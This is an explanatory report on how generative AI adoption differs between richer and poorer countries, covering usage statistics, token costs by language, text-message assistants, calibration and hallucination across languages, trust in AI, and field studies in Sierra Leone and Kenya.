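Microsoft estimates that about 19% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft reports that the gap between richer and poorer countries is widening, OpenAI reports that it is closing, and Anthropic finds that use of its assistant, Claude, has become slightly more concentrated. These findings conflict less than they appear to because the companies measure different things.

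### Microsoft's widening gap

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product. The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from a report by InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency. The Global North means rich industrial countries, and the Global South means most of Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia.

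| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South has grown steadily in percentage points, but the relative gap has hardly changed because use rose by about a quarter in both. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to each group's starting level, use grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the next quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, but the gap in percentage points still widened.

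The ratio is probably the more useful figure for the effect on knowledge, because in the simple model of who gains, a group's gain is proportional to its adoption rate. If users in both groups act on answers equally often, the assistant has to improve on the old source 1.78 times as much in the South for the two populations to gain equally, up from 1.75 times in early 2025.

A smaller share of people use AI in the South, but many more people live there. Microsoft's world average implies that the South has about 79% of the world's working-age people, and therefore roughly two thirds of its AI users.

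Much of the gap in adoption comes from differences in internet access. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing the early 2026 adoption rates by these figures gives adoption of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the North-South ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. These results are approximate because the internet figures are older and cover people of all ages.

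*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues), the technical paper behind Microsoft's estimates, found an even smaller difference for the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those it estimated separately. Only 9% of working-age people there used AI, but 23% of those online did, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. The paper concludes that the main barrier is access, not lack of interest. However, the first people in a poor country to get online are often richer and better educated than those who follow, so later arrivals may take up AI more slowly.

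### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft can't observe most of the people it counts, so it extrapolates from Windows computers and tablets whose owners share usage data. It calculates the proportion of active users on these devices who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, multiplies it by an estimate of how many working-age people have such a device, and adds an allowance for phones.

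Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and 40% of working-age people have a computer or tablet. Multiplying the two gives 12% of the working-age population. If people in the country browse the web 1.5 times as much on phones as on computers, the method adds another 18% for phones. It then subtracts 2% for people who use AI on both, leaving about 28%. Well over half of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their browsing. The assumption matters even more in countries where most people only have a phone.

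Other steps also make the figures for poor countries uncertain. The method sets a minimum of 10% for the device estimate, however few people own a computer, which could overstate AI use in the poorest places. It excludes people who use their computers for less than 90 minutes a month. Where few owners share their data, particularly in parts of Europe, it moves the estimate towards the global average. Data is sparse for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

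Many African countries don't have their own figure. Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and eight others share one regional estimate, 8.71% in the 2025 data. Misra and colleagues divide this by each country's internet access to estimate AI use among people online, which gives 13% for Ghana and 48% for Burkina Faso. Both results start from the same estimate, so they differ only because internet access does. The same method gives 55% for Burundi and 45% for France, a gap that is almost certainly an artefact.

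Microsoft's broad finding that people in rich countries use AI more probably doesn't depend on these details. But the data can't show whether Ghana is catching up with Nigeria, and a change of a point or two across the Global South may partly reflect the assumptions.

### OpenAI's closing gap

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), weekly ChatGPT users have grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. OpenAI counts each account that sent a message in the past week as a weekly user. It measures growth relative to each group's starting level, so groups that began with very few users can show very high growth rates.

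This is compatible with a widening gap. Suppose adoption rises from 0.5% to 5% in a poor region and from 8% to 32% in a rich one. Adoption has grown tenfold in the poor region and fourfold in the rich one, so the ratio between them has fallen from 16 to 6.4, but the difference has grown from 7.5 to 27 percentage points. OpenAI's series also begins less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, while the Microsoft series above begins in 2025, by which time poorer countries may have done much of their relative catching up.

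OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "the adoption gap is closing". Its evidence is a map showing how 144 countries moved in a ranking of messages per person between the first and second quarters of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps. A country that goes from 9 messages per person to 20 moves up a place if it passes another country at 15, even if the leading country has gone from 100 to 150 and is now further ahead. The map also highlights Australia, Austria and Italy, so the countries that rose weren't all poor.

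OpenAI has much better data than Microsoft on what people do with ChatGPT, but it can't observe their use of other assistants. If people in rich countries moved to Claude or Gemini, the gap in ChatGPT use would shrink even if the gap in overall AI use didn't. OpenAI's figures also exclude users under 18, company accounts and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate.

National averages can hide large differences between groups, such as men and women. OpenAI estimates from first names that women now send most ChatGPT messages worldwide. But in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, use is heavily concentrated among people with typically male names. Guessing gender from names is imprecise, and OpenAI excludes countries where it can't classify at least half of the users.

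### Claude use and national income

Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. Anthropic reports that India had 5.8% of conversations in November 2025, second only to the United States. But India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, which would give it an index of about 0.3.

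Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of "per-capita usage" in February 2026, up from 45%. The calculation appears to add up every country's rate without weighting by population, so Singapore counts as much as India, and the 48% is not a share of conversations. If use per person were the same everywhere, any 20 of about 114 countries would account for about 18%. Within the United States, by contrast, the share of the ten leading states fell from 40% to 38%.

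These figures cover a single week, and Claude has an unusual set of users. About 35% of conversations on its consumer site involve computing or mathematical work. A country with few programmers could therefore have little Claude use even if most of its people regularly asked another assistant about health or school.

In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that income explains the uneven adoption well. On average, a country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person, a figure called an elasticity. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) argues that this average hides large differences. Strauss divided the 114 countries into thirds by income and estimated an elasticity of 0.76 for the poorest, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.63 for the richest. Among the poorest countries, one twice as rich as another would be expected to have about 69% more Claude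 use per person, compared with only 36% more in the middle third.

Allowing for such differences also makes the overall figure much less certain. Strauss's range is 0.33 to 0.74, compared with Anthropic's 0.61 to 0.77. He suggests that education, English proficiency, infrastructure and regulation matter more than income for middle-income countries, though his analysis doesn't test those factors.

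Strauss makes a good case that income is a weak guide to differences in Claude use among middle-income countries. But he also concludes that these countries use Claude more than their wealth predicts, which doesn't follow. A weak relationship means that the richer countries in the group don't use it much more than the poorer ones, but the whole group could still use it less than expected. He also says that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries, but his middle third excludes China, which isn't in the data, and India and Indonesia, which he counts as low-income.

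Across all countries, income still predicts AI use well. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. Individual countries can look very different depending on the assistant. Strauss finds that the Gulf states use Claude less than their wealth would suggest, while the United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking at 73%.

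### Whether better answers attract users

Language is one plausible reason why AI use differs between countries with similar incomes. In South Korea, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, while the American share rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the Korean surge partly to improvements in the models' Korean. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

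At the same time, the South Korean government was also promoting AI in schools and public services, and images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became a craze on social media. South Korea is also rich and has excellent internet access, so better answers alone might not have the same effect in Ethiopia. But if quality does attract users, countries whose languages models handle badly will tend to have both worse answers and fewer people using assistants.

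Late starters may also take time to learn how to use an assistant. Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier. The difference was still 4 points after allowing for the task, model, country and other factors. Practice may explain only part of this advantage, because Claude judged which conversations were successful and people who found it useless had probably stopped using it.

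### Free and paid plans

Adoption figures count people on free plans the same as those who pay for the best model available. ChatGPT's plans for individuals are Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Plus costs $20 a month and includes automatic access to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Paid Claude accounts can use all of Anthropic's model classes. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample of those accounts, 51% of use was of Opus, then the most capable class.

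Answer quality can depend substantially on the model. GPT-5.4-mini did worse than the larger frontier models on the INCLUDE-2.0 exam questions, and in the HealMed medical test the gap between proprietary and freely downloadable models was much bigger in Swahili and Zulu. Speakers of those languages may therefore lose more answer quality than English speakers when they use a cheap model, and they are usually less able to pay for a better one.

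The next table compares the price of a year of Plus with GDP per person, using the income figures in Misra and colleagues' paper and assuming Plus costs $20 a month everywhere.

| Country | GDP per person | Cost of Plus as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $84,734 | 0.3% |
| Germany | $54,343 | 0.4% |
| Brazil | $10,295 | 2.3% |
| India | $2,481 | 9.7% |
| Pakistan | $1,365 | 17.6% |
| Sierra Leone | $758 | 31.7% |

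Companies can upgrade their free plans at any time. OpenAI sells its Go plan for less than Plus, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offers its chatbot free. So the difference between free and paid answers may be small for simple questions, such as which documents a passport application requires. It is likely to be larger for questions that need a long search or careful reasoning.

### What the threefold difference in reasoning means

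OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that leading countries use three times as much model reasoning per person as lagging ones. The highest averages are in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, so this gap is not evidence that rich countries get better answers.

OpenAI calculated its per-person figures for more than 70 countries by dividing reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, by the number of monthly Plus users, who are paying subscribers. As OpenAI notes, $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually heavy users. Anthropic similarly found that people in some countries with low adoption use Claude for more complex tasks. This is probably because early adopters with technical jobs still dominate there.

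If one adult in 1,000 pays for Plus in a poor country and 50 in 1,000 do in a rich one, and each subscriber in the poor country uses three times as much reasoning, the rich country still uses about 17 times as much per inhabitant. A ranking by reasoning use per subscriber puts the poor country first, but nearly everyone there has a cheaper plan or no assistant.

Once people have a ChatGPT account, they seem to use it to look things up at fairly similar rates in different countries. Among all users with accounts, people in Singapore send over three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country, but for information and creative media, users in the leading countries send only 46% more. Among Plus subscribers, use of web search also varies much less between countries than use of advanced tools such as data analysis.

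Even in well-funded workplaces, some people don't use the AI features available to them. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

### Where services are unavailable

Some people can't get a particular assistant at any price, because the company doesn't offer it in their country or the government restricts it. DeepSeek has filled much of this gap. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek accounts for 89% of AI use in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek is also two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, helped by its price and by partnerships with Chinese firms such as Huawei.

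AI use in a country can change quickly when a new model becomes available. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people using AI in China rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. Microsoft has limited data for China and several other countries where DeepSeek is popular, so these estimates are rough.

When people can't use an assistant, the effect on answer quality depends on what they can use instead. A Russian speaker who can't use ChatGPT may get good answers in Russian from DeepSeek or a local product. If only one or two companies' models handle a language well, its speakers lose much more when those companies don't operate in their country.

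### Why some languages need more tokens

Companies that build their own services on a language model usually pay by the token, and the same sentence can take far more tokens in one language than in another. The difference comes from how developers make the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. A common method starts with single bytes, the basic units of stored text, and scans a large sample for the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. It merges that pair into a new unit, then repeats until it has filled a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more tokens. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the sample remain split into several.

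The script can add to the disadvantage. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, but a character in Amharic or Telugu takes three. The tokeniser therefore starts with nine bytes for the three-character Amharic greeting "ሰላም" (*selam*), compared with five for "Hello".

Newer tokenisers have greatly reduced the difference. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages. The previous tokeniser had split the greeting into 27 tokens in English and 159 in Telugu, an Indian language with over 80 million speakers. The new tokeniser, which OpenAI kept for GPT-5, split it into 24 tokens in English and 45 in Telugu.

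Suppose a health service answers 100,000 questions a month. In English, each question and its supporting documents take 1,000 tokens, and each answer takes 500. At invented prices of $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes, one English answer costs 0.7 cents. If the Telugu text expands as much as the greeting did, the monthly bills are as follows.

| Tokeniser | English | Telugu |
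|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o | $788 | $4,638 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | $700 | $1,313 |

Telugu still costs 88% more with the newer tokeniser, though this figure comes from a single greeting and a medical text could give a different ratio. Reasoning can reduce the percentage. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in English, whichever language the user writes in, each answer costs an extra cent and the Telugu service is only 36% more expensive overall.

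ChatGPT subscribers pay the same whatever language they use, so the difference in cost between languages mostly affects local organisations. A clinic or school with a fixed budget may respond to a higher cost per answer by choosing a weaker model, giving it fewer documents or limiting the length of its answers.

### Assistants by text message

Some people who use an assistant have never been online. In 2023 Africell, a mobile network operator in several African countries, launched AfriGPT, which answers questions by text message. Similar services have since appeared elsewhere in Africa and in South Asia. Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* describes the service in Sierra Leone, which he and Johanna Barop are studying with Africell.

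A customer there might use AfriGPT instead of ChatGPT because they have only a basic phone, the local network is too slow for the internet, or they can't afford mobile data. Levine thinks cost is probably the biggest constraint. Even text messages don't reach everyone, since fewer than half of Sierra Leonean adults own a mobile phone of any kind.

AfriGPT costs $0.03 for a day of unlimited messages or $0.44 for a month. At the monthly rate, a year costs 0.7% of Sierra Leone's GDP per person, far less than the 6.1% for a basic data plan in the median least developed country but a larger share than a year of ChatGPT Plus takes in Germany. Many customers buy a single day every few months and use it heavily, although a month costs only as much as 15 separate days. This suggests that even these prices limit how often people ask.

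The companies' statistics mostly miss these users. Microsoft counts visits to websites from Windows devices, and OpenAI and Anthropic count people who use their own apps and sites. OpenAI also excludes people under 18, who make up nearly half the population of Sierra Leone, where the median age is 19.

Text messaging also limits both the question and the answer to 160 characters, or about 28 English words. A useful reply can fit in that space, as the 23-word answer about where to put a generator probably would. But a strict limit could make models leave out needed facts, as a saved preference for short answers did in Cahyono's tests.

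The limit is tighter in some languages. A text message holds only 70 characters if any of them is outside the standard set, which is mostly Latin letters. This affects all messages in Amharic. It can also affect messages in Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone, if the writer uses the letters *ɛ* or *ɔ* from its standard spelling.

Short messages make the service cheap to run. At the invented prices above, a 40-token question and a 40-token answer would together cost about 0.05 cents, so a $0.44 subscription would pay for around 900 answers, ignoring the cost of sending the messages. If each answer also needed 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the subscription would pay for only about 42. A company that charges so little therefore has a strong reason to choose a model that answers immediately.

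AfriGPT also has no memory, even of the previous message. A person who wants an easier explanation of an answer has to fit the whole question into a new message. Levine compares this to a web search, though most of the users have never done one. He expects them to ask more about farming, schoolwork and personal matters than about office work, and almost never about software.

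## Whether people can tell when an answer is worse

A wrong answer does most harm when the person who asked believes it. If an assistant is right 75% of the time and its users spot 60% of its mistakes, they believe 10 false answers in every hundred. Users who spot no mistakes would believe just as many from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. To spot a mistake, people need either a sign of doubt in the answer or something to check it against.

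### Confidence and accuracy

An assistant is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it calls 90% certain are right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions in each of two languages and sounds certain every time, but gets 90 right in the first language and 75 in the second. If users in both languages believe 80% of the answers, right or wrong, they form 8 false beliefs in the first language and 20 in the second.

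Now suppose that in the second language the assistant sounds certain about only 60 answers, of which 55 are right, and expresses doubt about the other 40, of which 20 are right. If users believe 30% of the doubtful answers, they end up with 10 false beliefs instead of 20. They also have 50 true beliefs instead of 60, unless they look up the doubtful answers. This works best if the assistant expresses doubt about wrong answers much more often than right ones. If it hedged 40 answers at random, users would have 15 false beliefs and only 45 true ones.

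### Reliance on answers that sound certain

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how often confident answers were wrong and how often people relied on them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models about 7,500 exam questions in five languages, and prompted the models to express certainty or doubt in each answer. Crowdworkers then rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded. Of its answers that sounded strongly certain, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. GPT-4o also made more mistakes overall outside English, which may explain much of the difference.

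To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 speakers of each of three languages, all of whom also spoke English. Participants read hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. For answers that sound strongly certain, multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate gives the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer.

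| Language | GPT-4o's strongly certain answers that were wrong | Strongly certain answers people relied on | Risk of relying on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

People were somewhat more cautious with answers in French and German than in English, but not enough to offset the extra errors. They relied on answers more in Japanese, so the risk of relying on a wrong one was nearly 1.6 times as high as in English. The same bilingual people relied less on the English versions, so the difference isn't just that Japanese speakers are more trusting.

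These risks apply only to answers that sounded strongly certain, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. Out of 100 answers of any kind, people would therefore rely on about 3 wrong but certain-sounding ones in English, 5 in German and at most 5 in Japanese. Participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so hedging protected them less in Japanese.

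All of these languages are well resourced, and the models are now old. Combining the two rates also assumes people would treat exam questions like geography trivia. In ordinary use, models rarely express confidence unless asked, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

The same degree of hedging can also sound different to speakers of different languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), seven to ten people per language judged how sure an AI seemed in answers written by GPT-5 mini. Hindi and Italian speakers perceived more confidence in the most weakly confident wording than speakers of the other five languages did, while Japanese speakers perceived less in the most strongly confident wording. So Japanese speakers may hear less certainty in an answer and still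 rely on it more, although these panels were very small.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 small and medium-sized models on 1,000 questions in each language. Models were best calibrated in English, though the difference from French wasn't significant. Calibration still differed by language after accounting for accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage produced the worst calibration of the methods they compared. A user who asks "How sure are you?" may therefore get a number that is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

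*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models" in a range of languages, including less widely used ones. These models assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. Companies use them to sort requests or block harmful ones, and often accept a decision only if its probability is above a fixed threshold. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

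A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. A company would accept about 850 of 1,000 English decisions, and 43 of those would be wrong. In Tamil it would accept about 800, and 80 of those would be wrong. Raising the Tamil threshold until accepted decisions were 95% accurate again would cut the number accepted to about 600. Better calibration would therefore give Tamil speakers fewer false answers but many more "I don't know" responses.

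These are not chat assistants, but older research points in the same direction. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. Models also seldom refuse when they handle a language badly. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), they produced poor translations, broken code or text in the wrong language far more often than they refused.

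### How often models invent facts

Researchers disagree about whether models invent more facts in low-resource languages. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, gave 11 small open-weight models over 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. A separate model compared the answers with the articles and flagged tokens that seemed false or unsupported. Since this detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count:

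estimated rate = (flagged tokens × precision) / (all tokens × recall)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are invented, and recall is the share of invented tokens that the detector flags. If it flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, the estimated rate of invented tokens is (100 × 0.6 / 0.75) / 1,000, or 8%.

The estimated share of invented material ranged from 5.8% of tokens in Sindhi to 16.8% in Hebrew and did not correlate with the amount of text available in a language. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more invented material in total.

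Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found the opposite pattern when they gave five models a Wikipedia text with each question. The table shows how often their detector flagged at least one token in an answer as unsupported by the text.

| Language | Smallest model | Four larger models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 1–3% |
| German | 17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 52% | 8–13% |
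| Icelandic | 60% | 18–27% |

The first study tests what models produce from memory, while the second tests whether they stick to a text they are given. Both depend on detectors that may work worse in small languages. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate their figures for such languages, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had human annotations in only five languages, all high-resource. The low rate for Sindhi does not prove that the answers are good, because a vague answer can contain few invented facts and few useful ones. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner and Taïk, 2024), an earlier test with biographies in 19 languages, found differences in hallucination, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

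Commercial AI assistants make serious mistakes in widely spoken languages too. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found misrepresentation in every language and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers.

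Readers may not notice such errors. When annotators working with Obaid ul Islam and colleagues marked false passages in five languages, they judged about 40% likely to fool a reader and just under half unlikely to. The annotators had a Wikipedia article to compare with the text, which most readers don't have. But GPT-4 had inserted the errors deliberately, so natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

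### Trust in AI by country

People in poorer countries generally report more trust in AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Nigeria had the highest figure, at 79%, and Finland and Japan had the lowest, at 25–28%.

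"Trust" here means being willing to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. Each person answered about either AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources, so the figures don't measure trust in chat assistants specifically. Samples in emerging economies overrepresented graduates, who made up 78% of the Nigerian respondents. The difference between richer and poorer countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but the survey left out people who aren't online, and the adjustment can't correct for that.

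Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more at work tended to use it less critically, while those with more AI literacy tended to use it more critically. People in emerging economies report both more trust and more AI literacy. For example, 50% of them have had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies. Since trust and literacy are linked to critical use in opposite ways, the trust figures alone aren't enough to tell which group is more careful.

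### Whether trust is higher where answers are worse

Trust in AI is high both in places where models do poorly on the language benchmarks and in places where they do well, so the trust survey doesn't show that people trust AI most where it serves them worst. Nigeria has the highest trust and one of the largest shares of exam questions about regional facts that models miss in both languages. China also has high trust, but models answer questions in Chinese well. Even for Nigeria, the comparison may be misleading, because the graduates in the survey may mostly use assistants in English and for subjects on which the answers are good.

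People's survey answers can also differ from their behavior. Japan was among the least trusting countries in the survey, but in the bilingual experiment people relied on confident answers most in Japanese. That experiment at least has error rates and reliance rates for the same languages, and it doesn't support the claim, since French had the highest error rate of the four languages and the lowest reliance. But four languages of rich countries are too few to settle the matter.

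A better test would give people in several countries real AI answers to questions they might ask, in the language they normally use, and record which ones they believed. Researchers would need to count right and wrong answers separately, because a group that believes 80% of both can't tell them apart, while one that believes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has good reason for its trust.

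### Ways of checking an answer

The most obvious way to check an answer is to compare it with a second source in the same language. This can be very effective if the source's errors are independent of the assistant's. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the assistant and the source are each right 75% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong answer at random. They will agree on the right answer about 56% of the time and on the same wrong one about 2% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. But if both took the answer from the same web page, their agreement is no extra evidence that it is right.

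German speakers can usually find several independent web pages to check an answer against. Speakers of languages with few web pages often can't, though they may be able to ask a nurse or a teacher. People who text an assistant because they have no internet access can't search the web at all. A second AI model is a poor way to check answers in a language where the first is weak. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, asked models to detect invented content and found that the models did best in English and worst in Hindi.

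Prior knowledge lets people notice a mistake without searching. Someone who has studied biology may see that a medical answer confuses bacteria with viruses. People with more education have this protection on most academic subjects, so errors could widen a knowledge gap even if everyone receives the same answers. Knowing how assistants fail also helps. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) argues that people with high AI literacy can recognise likely errors early, while others have to depend more on trust.

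People who know English can ask again in English. A different answer is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which version is wrong. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports that, in a test of factual questions covering Indian languages, English is no longer always the best language, although most Indian languages still trail it. For local facts, the strongest models often do better in the local language. Even answers that agree may be wrong, because they come from the same model, which may lack the fact altogether.

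Most people don't speak English. They could ask the assistant to work in English and translate the result, but they would have to think of doing this and then trust the translation.

### Whether people catch local errors

People know their own surroundings, which is a reason for optimism. Models are often worst at regional knowledge, but residents may be the least likely to believe a false answer about their region. A Polish shopper would probably notice if a list of auction sites left out Allegro. Someone who speaks Bavarian would know that "Hiata" doesn't mean "hill", so they wouldn't believe the invented story about the dance of the hill girls.

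This works best for things that people see or use often, such as food, street names, prices and common words. It also works when a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm, as with wrong directions to a bus stop. A farmer who is told to buy a product sold only in Europe will find out at the local shop, after a wasted trip.

However, people mostly ask about things they don't know. Someone can live in Ghana without learning the rules for contesting a will there, how a court handles an appeal or what happened in their district a century ago. A wrong answer about these things may cause harm long before anyone discovers the error. Even a resident who rejects a false account of the inheritance rules still has to find a lawyer or an official who knows them.

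Outsiders lack the local knowledge that can expose a false answer. A Ghanaian might recognize that an account of a festival in their own town is invented, but a student in Canada who gets the same account has little reason to doubt it.

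## What people gain compared with the sources they had before

Few researchers have collected evidence on both an AI assistant and the source it replaces. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, and his colleagues did so in Sierra Leone, where 529 teachers could ask an AI assistant questions through WhatsApp. The teachers sent 40,350 queries over 17 months, about 76 each. Every month, more of them used the assistant than web search for help with their teaching.

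About 69% of their conversations were requests for facts or explanations of concepts, and another 11% were about lesson plans and tests. A search engine should be able to handle many of these, so the researchers could compare the assistant with Google on the same questions.

### Data, cost and local pages

The researchers entered a random sample of the teachers' questions into the Sierra Leonean version of Google, using an internet address in Freetown and a browser that imitated a common type of phone. The average web page in the results used 2,499 kilobytes of data and the average AI answer used 0.8, a ratio the researchers calculated as 3,107 to 1. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Björkegren gave a lower ratio of over 700 to 1, still a very large difference for someone with a slow or expensive connection.

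In Sierra Leone, a gigabyte of mobile data cost about $1.01 and could load about 420 average web pages, so a thousand pages cost $2.41. The cost of a thousand AI answers, including computing, fell from $30.70 in early 2022 to $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024. In the latest update, an AI answer costs 98% less than loading a web page. A teacher may save even more, because the organisation that runs the assistant often pays for the computing.

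Only about 2% of the search results were on Sierra Leonean web addresses. Roughly three quarters of these came from the education ministry, mostly as print-formatted documents, some over a hundred pages long. The researchers classed 86% of the results as American, but this included every address ending in ".com" or ".org", which people anywhere can register. The true share of local pages may therefore be somewhat higher than 2%.

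### Which answers teachers preferred

The researchers then recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate responses to 100 of the questions. Each rater saw ten questions, with either the assistant's answer or the text of a search result, and didn't know which it was. The raters thought 10% of the AI answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results. On five-point scales, they rated the AI answers 1.2 points more relevant and 1.1 points more helpful.

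Taken at face value, these ratings give *a* = 0.90 for the assistant and *b* = 0.69 for web search in the simple model of who gains. A teacher who switched from web search to the assistant would get accurate answers to about 21 more questions in every hundred. The assistant used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so *a* could be higher today.

The comparison probably makes web search look worse than it is. The researchers picked one of the top five results at random, but a person searching can skip a page that looks useless. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the five results contained most of the main ideas in the AI answer, but only 46% of individual results did. Some raters also marked off-topic pages as inaccurate, such as a page about "affect" for a question about "effect". The teachers had written their questions for a chatbot, so they might have worded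 them differently for Google. A patient searcher could do better than the ratings suggest, but would have to load several large pages.

The ratings also don't measure how well the assistant handles other languages or local facts. The teachers wrote in English, in which models tend to do best. To protect confidentiality, the researchers replaced three questions that named people, places or organisations in Sierra Leone. Replacing so few can't have changed the averages much, but models are often weakest on such questions. The sample was also small, at about 250 ratings. The researchers found at least three false statements in the 100 AI answers, including a claim that English has no two-letter words.

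For many people, the alternative to AI is textbooks, colleagues, neighbours or guesswork rather than web search. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa use the internet, and most customers of the text-message assistant AfriGPT have never searched the web. Their *b* depends on how often those other sources are right, which nobody has measured on the same questions.

Björkegren thinks AI could give many more people access to good advice on health and education, but he told OpenAI in August 2026 that there wasn't yet "bulletproof evidence" on many of these questions. (OpenAI announced at the same event that it would fund some of his next research.)

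### Business advice in Kenya

An answer can be better than the old source and still not help some people, because they have to decide what to do with it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly given access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits.

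The average seems to hide opposite effects on weak and strong performers. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The second estimate is less certain. If a weak business earned $100 a week and a strong one $200, changes of about that size would leave them with $90 and $230. The strong business would then earn about 2.6 times as much as the weak one, up from twice as much.

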